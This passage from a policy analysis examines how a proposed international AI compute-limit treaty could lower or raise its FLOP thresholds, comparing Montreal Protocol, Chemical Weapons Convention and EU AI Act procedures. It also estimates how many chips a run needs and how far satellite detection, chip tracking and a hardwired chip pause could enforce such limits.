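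The draft also leaves unclear whether the United States or China could veto an emergency cut during the thirty days. The general veto covers all decisions by the technical body, but if it applied from the first day, the emergency power would add very little. The draft also doesn't specify whether the Director-General may reissue the same cut on day 31. If that is allowed, the temporary power could become permanent. One country probably couldn't remove the Director-General by itself, since the council's decisions require consensus.

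That country could, however, wait for the Director-General's term to end. The term lasts four years and is renewable once, and the council appoints the successor. Either country could leave the office empty by rejecting every candidate, and then nobody could use the emergency power. The United States has done something similar at the World Trade Organization, where it blocked appointments to the appeals body until, in December 2019, too few members remained to hear cases.

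Article III does not restrict the emergency power to reductions, so a Director-General could raise the limit for thirty days on the ground that states urgently needed a stronger model for cyber defence. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, about 39,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, and the model would still exist after the old limit returned. The treaty should let the Director-General use the emergency power only to lower the limit.

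### If one country refuses a reduction

Suppose training becomes three times as efficient and the Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If, after thirty days, either the United States or China wants to keep the cut but the other refuses, the limit returns to 10²⁴ FLOP, and the other parties have no vote. Developers could then train a model within the limit that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began.

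The refusing country gains most if its training methods are better than it admits, because it then knows better than anyone how strong a model the old limit allows. It could also trade its consent for other concessions, such as looser chip controls. Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as protection against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, which it is, but it makes tightening them just as hard.

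A country whose proposed cut is refused can still get it by withholding approval for runs. Runs above 10²² FLOP need approval from both countries' inspectors, so American inspectors could turn down every run above 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, including those in China. The effective limit in this range is therefore whatever the more cautious government will approve. This makes a refusal to lower the formal limit much less damaging than it first appears. China could retaliate by blocking all American runs, but that would only make the limit stricter.

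Inspectors can't withhold approval for runs below the supervision threshold of 10²² FLOP, because developers don't have to ask for it. If one country refuses to lower that threshold, the other therefore can't compensate by denying approval. As methods improve, this refusal becomes more dangerous than a refusal to lower the ban threshold. Governments that insist on a veto over the ban might still accept a fixed schedule for lowering the supervision threshold, since that requires developers to report more runs without forbidding any outright.

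Threatening to leave would give the more cautious country little leverage. Withdrawal takes twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Because carrying out the threat would mean losing this hardware, the withdrawal terms favour whichever government is content with the existing limit.

### Tests of newly trained models

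Under Article XIII, the technical body may require tests of any model produced in a declared training run, and the results inform decisions about revising the thresholds. The body's own officials carry out the tests and may give governments a summary. The Director-General may release details if this could be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

If a model trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP matched one that had needed 2.4 × 10²⁴ when the treaty began, officials could infer that training had become three times as efficient and propose cutting the limit to a third. Scher and colleagues also say in their notes that the technical body should track new prompting methods, which might greatly improve an old model's results on an important test without more training.

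Testing, unlike a schedule, lets officials respond to progress they have measured. But by the time a test shows that the limit is too high, the tested model already exists, and Article XIII doesn't say what should happen to it. The tests also cover only declared runs, so they would miss progress in a hidden laboratory. Even a worrying result doesn't oblige anyone to lower the limit.

Drafters could make the response automatic. For example, if a model showed a dangerous ability on an agreed test, the limit would fall to half that model's compute until both countries agreed to restore it. The countries would have to choose the test before knowing whose model would trigger the cut, which might make it easier to agree. Because current tests are unreliable, the rule would sometimes lower the limit by mistake, but restoring the limit would be easier than recalling a model.

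### Formal amendment

Article XIV reserves amendments for fundamental changes, such as changing an article's purpose or who governs the agreement. The Executive Council circulates a proposed amendment with an explanation, and the amendment takes effect when the council's members agree. The other parties may recommend amendments but do not vote on or ratify them. An amendment could therefore bind Brazil even if Brazil's legislature had rejected it.

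This is quick by treaty standards, and few states seem likely to accept it. But the drafters had reason to avoid the usual process. They point out that states have never amended the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons or the Outer Space Treaty. Instead, parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty have adapted it through review conferences every five years, and states have negotiated new treaties on space.

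Scher and colleagues propose review conferences every three years and say the interval may need to be shorter. If efficiency tripled each year, it would rise 27-fold between conferences. All parties may attend, but Article XIV gives the conference no power to change the limit. It could therefore pressure the United States and China but not overrule them.

### Rules that bind a state that objects

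The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty phasing out ozone-damaging chemicals, has a procedure much better suited to lowering a compute limit. Parties can "adjust" the permitted production and consumption of a listed chemical without amending the treaty. They first try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide.

The original rule also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. States amended this rule to require separate majorities among developing countries covered by Article 5 and among all other parties, according to the text published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Neither group can outvote the other, but no single country has a veto. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the rule that these decisions bind all parties, normally starting six months after the parties receive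 notice.

An adjustment can be as simple as changing a number. On 7 December 1995, states cut a figure in the limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants and solvents, from 3.1 to 2.8 (*Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the change took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment instead. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* distinguishes the two procedures in its account of the 1992 Copenhagen meeting, where states adopted both adjustments and an amendment.

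A decision takes eight months to take effect, which is slow for AI. States must also circulate proposals six months before the meeting, so the process takes at least fourteen months. In that time, training efficiency would rise 3.6-fold if it tripled every year, and almost 15-fold if it grew tenfold every year. A compute treaty could copy the voting rule but would need much shorter deadlines.

The Chemical Weapons Convention separates amendments from technical changes to its annexes, and Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing this distinction. A single negative vote blocks an amendment. But under Article XV of the convention, an annex change recommended by the Executive Council passes if no state objects within 90 days. If one does, the conference of all parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus, and an approved change binds the objector too. States used this article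 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's lists of chemicals. They made the first proposal in October 2018, and the change took effect in June 2020.

The precedent is weaker than it looks because the convention already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing Novichoks mainly brought them under declaration and inspection rules. Cutting a compute limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would ban training runs that had been legal, and states may not regard that as a technical matter.

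The European Union's AI Act provides the fastest route of the three. Under Article 51, the European Commission can change the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, to keep up with developments such as better algorithms. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. A single member state can't block it. But the member states have already accepted that the EU can make law for them, and models that cross the threshold are subject to duties rather than banned.

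| Procedure | Who can change the number | Can one objecting state stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Consensus, or two-thirds with a majority in both groups of countries | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention annex change | All parties by silence, or their conference by two-thirds | No |
| AI Act delegated act | European Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | No |
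| Miotti's yearly conference | The draft doesn't say | It could probably keep the old limit for itself |
| Scher and colleagues' technical body | Technical body, subject to veto | Yes if it is the United States or China, otherwise no |

No single state has a veto under any of the three existing procedures. The United States and China would probably not accept that for a limit on their leading technology companies, and Scher and colleagues may be right that no agreement can work without them. As a compromise, both countries could keep a veto, but a reduction would fail only if both used it. Either country could then stop the other from blocking a cut that the technical body had recommended. The World Trade Organization has a similar rule for trade disputes, under which it adopts a ruling unless its members reject it by consensus.

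### Runs, models and investments caught by a cut

A reduction can take effect while a run is under way. Suppose inspectors have approved a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer has completed 5 × 10²³ when the limit falls to 3.3 × 10²³. Even if the developer stops the run immediately, the model will already be over the new limit.

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't specify which limit applies to a training run if the limit is lowered before the run ends. It requires a state that discovers a run above the limit to report and halt it, and the developer may resume only with the technical body's approval. Read literally, this covers a run that exceeds the limit only because the limit fell. Officials would then have to decide whether the developer may finish the model, may keep it unfinished, or must delete it.

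Letting approved runs finish after a cut would usually do little harm. At the drafters' assumed speed, 1,000 H100s complete the whole run in about ten and a half days. With 100 chips it takes fifteen weeks, so a developer could start a deliberately slow run just before a cut. Requiring approved runs to finish within thirty days would prevent most of this. An emergency cut should stop approved runs immediately. If the cut lapsed after thirty days, the developer would have lost only a month.

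The drafts differ more sharply over finished models. Miotti's ban extends to possession and use, so if states lowered the threshold, a company would have to delete a model that had been legal the day before. If it had published the model, nobody could recover every copy. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans only training, so the owner could keep using the model.

If the main limit falls, the limit on further training of existing models should fall with it. Scher and colleagues set this post-training limit separately, at 10²³ FLOP, and nothing in their draft lowers it along with the main one. If only the main limit fell, to 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, the owner of an older, larger model could train it further with almost a third as much compute as anyone could use to train a new one.

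A state may also have bought chips in reliance on the old limit, and the higher that limit was, the more it could lose. If Anyone Builds It's *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* puts the price of nine H100s at at least $270,000, or $30,000 each. At that price, the 43 or so needed to finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months would cost about $1.3 million. The chips needed to finish a run at Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time would cost about $1.3 billion. The owner could still use the chips to run existing models, so the purchase would rarely be a total loss.

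*The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* addressed a similar problem with unfinished factories. It let some states add the output of such plants to their 1986 baseline, provided that the plants were complete by the end of 1990 and national consumption stayed within 0.5 kilograms per person. Such an exception does limited harm to the ozone layer because the damage builds up with total emissions, but a single exempted AI training run might produce a dangerous model. Paying compensation would be safer than permitting the run, but Scher and colleagues do not provide for it.

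### Raising the limit

Both drafts allow for the possibility that AI will one day be safe enough to develop further. The future agency in Miotti's draft could lift the ban given "compelling evidence" of safety, but it would also carry out research on powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. Lifting the ban wouldn't be enough to permit human-level AI or superintelligence, because Article II separately forbids both at any amount of compute, and the agency has no stated power to change that.

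Scher and colleagues give a fuller list of possible conditions. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), and broad agreement that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that proceeded cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

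None of these conditions appears in the treaty's articles. Legally, the technical body could raise the limit by the same procedure it uses to lower it, without any evidence of safety, as long as neither the United States nor China objected. Both governments could easily stay silent under pressure from their own companies.

The argument for making the limit harder to raise than to lower is that setting it too high could do far more harm than setting it too low. *If Anyone Builds It* applies this to the number of chips people may own without monitoring, arguing that a limit that is too low hampers a few people's projects, while one that is too high kills everyone. This overstates the certainty of disaster and leaves out medical or scientific benefits that a strict limit might delay. But a weaker version is persuasive, because governments can reverse a mistaken cut within months but can't reliably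 take back a model once someone has copied it.

A rule that makes the limit easier to lower than to raise is also open to abuse. If either country could impose a threefold cut every year and both had to agree to undo it, one of them could bring the limit from 10²⁴ down to about 10²¹ FLOP in a little over six years, perhaps to hold back the other's industry. Scher and colleagues themselves worry that overzealous officials would impose restrictions with little benefit. It would help to require a recommendation from the technical body before each cut and to let a cut expire after two years unless new tests supported it.

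The treaty could require both countries' explicit consent for any increase, along with published test results and a waiting period in which other parties could respond. The first step could be a single supervised run at twice the existing limit, followed by tests before anyone decided on another. Going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP by doubling would take four runs. Each run would still involve some danger, because nobody could test the model before it was trained.

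## How low a limit can go and still be checked

States check a compute limit by finding and watching chips. A 100-day training run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 120,000 H100s, which fill a very large data centre. A run of the same length at 10²⁴ FLOP, where Scher and colleagues would start their ban, takes about 120 H100s. On the best public evidence, satellite images reliably reveal facilities with 10,000 or more chips. To enforce a limit that smaller facilities could break, inspectors have to rely on sales records, informants and control over chip production.

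### Turning a limit into chips and days

With 8-bit arithmetic and chips kept busy half the time, as Scher and colleagues assume, an H100 has a top speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day it performs:

0.5 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 8.55 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day

Dividing 10²⁴ by this figure gives about 11,700 chip-days, so a 100-day run takes 117 chips.

| Training run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
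|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.2 | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ | 12 | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 120 | 2 years | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 1,200 | 20 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | 12,000 | 200 years | 117 days |
| 10²⁷ | 120,000 | 2,000 years | 3.2 years |

These figures assume an efficient developer, which is the case inspectors should plan for. A developer who trained in 16-bit format and kept the chips busy 40 percent of the time would need 2.5 times as many chips, or about 290 for the 100-day run at 10²⁴ FLOP.

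Scher and colleagues would allow someone to own up to 16 H100s without monitoring. With that many, the owner could do a 10²² FLOP run, which needs approval, about once a week, and could reach the 10²³ FLOP limit on further training of an existing model in just over ten weeks. Inspectors couldn't catch either violation by looking for chips, because owning those chips is legal. They would need a tip from someone who knew what the chips were being used for. The hardware rule gives much protection only to the main ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because a run that size would take about two years on 16 H100s. To make a 10²³ FLOP run take as long, the drafters would have to lower the cap to 1.6 H100s.

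### Which part of enforcement fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure new chips go into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared existing chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the limit falls.

Monitoring known chips works much the same way at any limit. A lower limit covers more owners, so monitoring costs more, but each chip is no harder to check. Inspectors can watch the machines, measure their power use and network traffic, and repeat part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. If doubts remain, they can have the chips switched off as a last resort, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that this ends the economic benefit of running existing models, which the treaty is supposed to preserve.

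Undeclared chips are harder to check because inspectors don't know where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. It has located the buildings that house 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million without a known owner is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

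If each of those million chips was as fast as an H100 and one government had them all, that government could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 12 days. Most of the chips probably belong to many small owners, so this is an extreme upper bound. But public records alone can't rule out a large secret facility.

The figure of 10,000 H100s comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s draw. It missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

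Cooling needs are also a reason to expect a cutoff somewhere in this range. A facility with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. Facilities with fewer chips can use ordinary commercial cooling, so they stand out less.

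Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on this single open-source study, which shows that facilities of 10 megawatts can be detected but not that smaller ones can't. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the results would fit a cutoff of 4,000 H100s just as well. Intelligence agencies may also have better methods than the public. Deliberate concealment, however, could raise the smallest detectable size, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

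The number of data centres to check grows quickly when smaller ones are included. A 2023 survey estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. An international inspectorate could visit all of the larger ones, but it would need a far bigger staff to visit all of the smaller ones too. The survey also probably missed some of the smaller ones.

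If inspectors relied on satellites alone, the lowest limit they could enforce would be around 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A facility with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape notice, can perform 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months. This limit assumes the violator won't wait longer than nine months. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP has some margin, because the same facility would need more than three years to reach it, but it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours.

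### Why the MIRI draft stops at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues therefore don't rely on satellites to enforce a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. They would cap unmonitored clusters at 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, but satellites can reliably find only clusters at least 625 times that size. Intelligence agencies and police would look for smaller clusters by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, power data, short-notice inspections and whistleblower reports.

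The drafters considered letting owners volunteer their chips for monitoring, which would be easier politically. They rejected this because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. They also don't think remote checks are ready to replace inspectors. An owner whose chips nobody had located could decline to install the software those checks require.

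The rule depends on governments finding nearly all existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use work only on monitored chips, so they can't show that nobody is training a model in a secret data centre. If inspectors missed 120 H100s in one place, about six in every million chips, someone could use them for a 100-day training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP over the same period would need about six in every thousand.

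No government could count chips that accurately, but it may not have to. Missing chips would probably be scattered, and most of their owners would have no interest in training a forbidden model. More importantly, a model that breaks the limit isn't necessarily dangerous. If danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP, training a dangerous model would take about 1.2 million H100s running for 100 days, and inspectors who missed a cluster of 120 would still have an excellent chance of finding one that large. A low legal limit therefore leaves room for enforcement mistakes.

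Better training methods shrink this margin. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model starts at 10²⁸ FLOP and falls threefold each year, it will take about three and a half years to reach the amount that 10,000 H100s can supply in nine months. If it falls tenfold each year, it will take about 1.6 years. Once the requirement reaches 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap on unmonitored chips offers little protection.

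To keep up with a threefold yearly fall, states would have to lower the cap from 16 H100s to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and inspectors would then have to track individual machines.

A limit would also be easier to check now than later. Barnett, who also helped draft the treaty, writes that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but that the absolute number of chips elsewhere will grow unless governments intervene. States that expect a ban may stockpile chips before it starts and may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres. He considers wide dispersal of chips close to irreversible, so he recommends that governments act early to keep the option of a ban open, even if they aren't ready to adopt one.

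### Controlling production instead of searching

Some advocates of a ban focus more on the supply of new chips than on finding existing ones. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that governments could easily stop AI chip production, and that monitoring a few key suppliers would be enough to prevent anyone from secretly replacing it.

A compute limit is easier to check because few companies supply the parts and machines needed for advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre.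 If they lose confidence in the tracking, governments can close the factories.

Control over chip production barely depends on the compute limit, at least for now. A violator who needs only 120 chips might find it easier to divert them during transport than one who needs 120,000, but both need chips from the same few factories. If the limit fell so far that much simpler chips were enough, a small secret factory might become feasible. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors would become unable to find hidden computing facilities long before that, since a factory is larger and easier to find than the computers it supplies.

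If states fully controlled production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty started. The hidden stock couldn't grow after that, and owners couldn't easily replace chips that broke. Barnett also thinks tracking new chips is much easier than finding those already sold.

Chips already sold are enough to break a low limit. If each of the 20.2 million existing chips were as fast as an H100, they could form about 168,000 clusters able to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, but only about 168 able to reach 10²⁷. Scher and colleagues object to plans that cover only new chips for the same reason. They argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, even if they are a small share of the world's total. Controlling chip production can therefore provide most of the enforcement for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. With a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would still face a hard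 search for clusters of existing chips, and controlling production would mainly keep that search from getting harder.

### Faster chips and training across several sites

The 16-chip cap is measured in H100-equivalents, so faster chips don't change how much computing it allows. If a new chip is four times as fast as an H100, anyone may keep four of them unmonitored. But as computing gets cheaper, more people will be able to afford a cluster at the cap.

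Satellite detection doesn't adjust in the same way because it depends on a facility's size, power and cooling. If new chips perform twice as many operations for the same electricity, a 10-megawatt facility would be as fast as 20,000 H100s and could perform 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months. The lowest limit that satellites can enforce would double, while better training methods would require states to lower the legal limit. Control over chip production helps here as well, because if all new chips go to monitored facilities, hidden facilities have only the chips they had when the treaty began.

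The conversion also assumes that each run uses a single site. Spreading a run across sites would weaken the 16-chip cap, as it does a speed cap. Eight 16-chip clusters working together with no loss of speed would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months instead of two years.

Barnett discusses several responses to projects that split their chips among unmonitored clusters. States could limit the amount of memory in an unmonitored cluster, since large models need a lot of it, or lower the cap on the cluster's size, although a lower cap would make the search for chips more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for unusual data transfers, or assign intelligence agencies to find such projects. None of these is as simple as counting the chips in one building. A treaty could also apply the cap to all the unmonitored chips a person or company controls, wherever they are, so that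 splitting them up gives no legal advantage.

### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. Under the pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run finished models efficiently but restrict some of the operations needed for training. Governments could also require chips that run only approved models.

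*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an article by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint carried in English, describes a chip with a single model's parameters built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but few companies want hardware tied to a model that will be out of date within months. A pause on new models would remove that problem. As production of these inference-only chips grew, states would phase out older chips, perhaps keeping some in internationally run centres for declared research.

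The plan still requires governments to find most of the existing chips. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian argues that they could, because chips leave "massive paper trails" and American businesses report large equipment purchases to claim tax deductions. The deductions are a good reason to expect honest records from companies, but they don't help find chips in a secret state project, because governments don't claim them.

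Fithian thinks verification has to begin with how large a violation is worth worrying about. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced released model, probably took more than 100,000 chips four to six months. If those chips were no faster than H100s and worked as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume, 100,000 of them would have performed between 1.0 and 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Eichengreen and colleagues say that going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the violator would have to disguise this as ordinary inference. They concede someone training a small model on one computer might be impossible to catch.

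The proposal would stop advances at the frontier but wouldn't enforce a low limit on all training. That makes it much easier to verify than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but it also means the proposal works only as long as frontier training needs a lot of chips.

Eichengreen and colleagues write that the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. Their article gives no rate for that improvement, but we can calculate the fastest rate that would keep a banned run detectable for ten years. Suppose an Astra-sized run takes 100,000 chips at the start and inspectors reliably find every cluster above 10,000. A violator could do the same run unnoticed once training was ten times as efficient. Efficiency would take at least ten years to improve that much only if it grew by no more than about 1.26× a year. The table repeats the calculation for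 better inspections and for a run ten times the size of Astra's.

| Smallest cluster inspectors reliably find | Highest yearly gain for an Astra-sized run | Highest yearly gain for a run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 1.26× | 1.6× |
| 1,000 chips | 1.6× | 2.0× |
| 100 chips | 2.0× | 2.5× |
| 16 chips | 2.4× | 3.0× |

The right-hand column matters more, because a violator gains little by matching Astra if people can keep using Astra itself. Even so, at the commonly cited rate of 3× a year, a ten-year pause would require inspectors to find nearly every cluster above 16 chips. At 10× a year, even a run ten times the size of Astra's would need only 10,000 chips after two years.

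A decade is therefore plausible only if the pause itself slows progress in training methods. The pause may slow that progress more than a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would, because researchers would gradually lose the machines they use for experiments. But existing chips would last for some time, and inference-only chips could still run models that suggest new methods.

Halting production would also make it harder for a country to break the agreement openly. Existing chips stay in use under the draft by Scher and colleagues, who acknowledge that a country that defied the treaty might be able to move quickly. They think rebuilding might take a decade or more if states instead dismantled the chips and the factories. The hardwired pause would move gradually towards having no such chips or factories, while letting people keep using AI.

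*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes how a pause on training could become harder to enforce if states kept adding ordinary chips. A country that secretly advanced its methods could catch up with the frozen frontier sooner, because it would start with more computing power. Monitoring would have to become stricter and more expensive every year, and the two sides might give up on the agreement before either had caught up. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP, for example, takes 117 days on a million H100s but 12 days on ten million, which leaves other governments little time to notice and respond.

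The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can confirm that the other is pausing too. Fithian says the tools for confirming this are still in development. He finds the scale of the task reassuring because, he says, all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.
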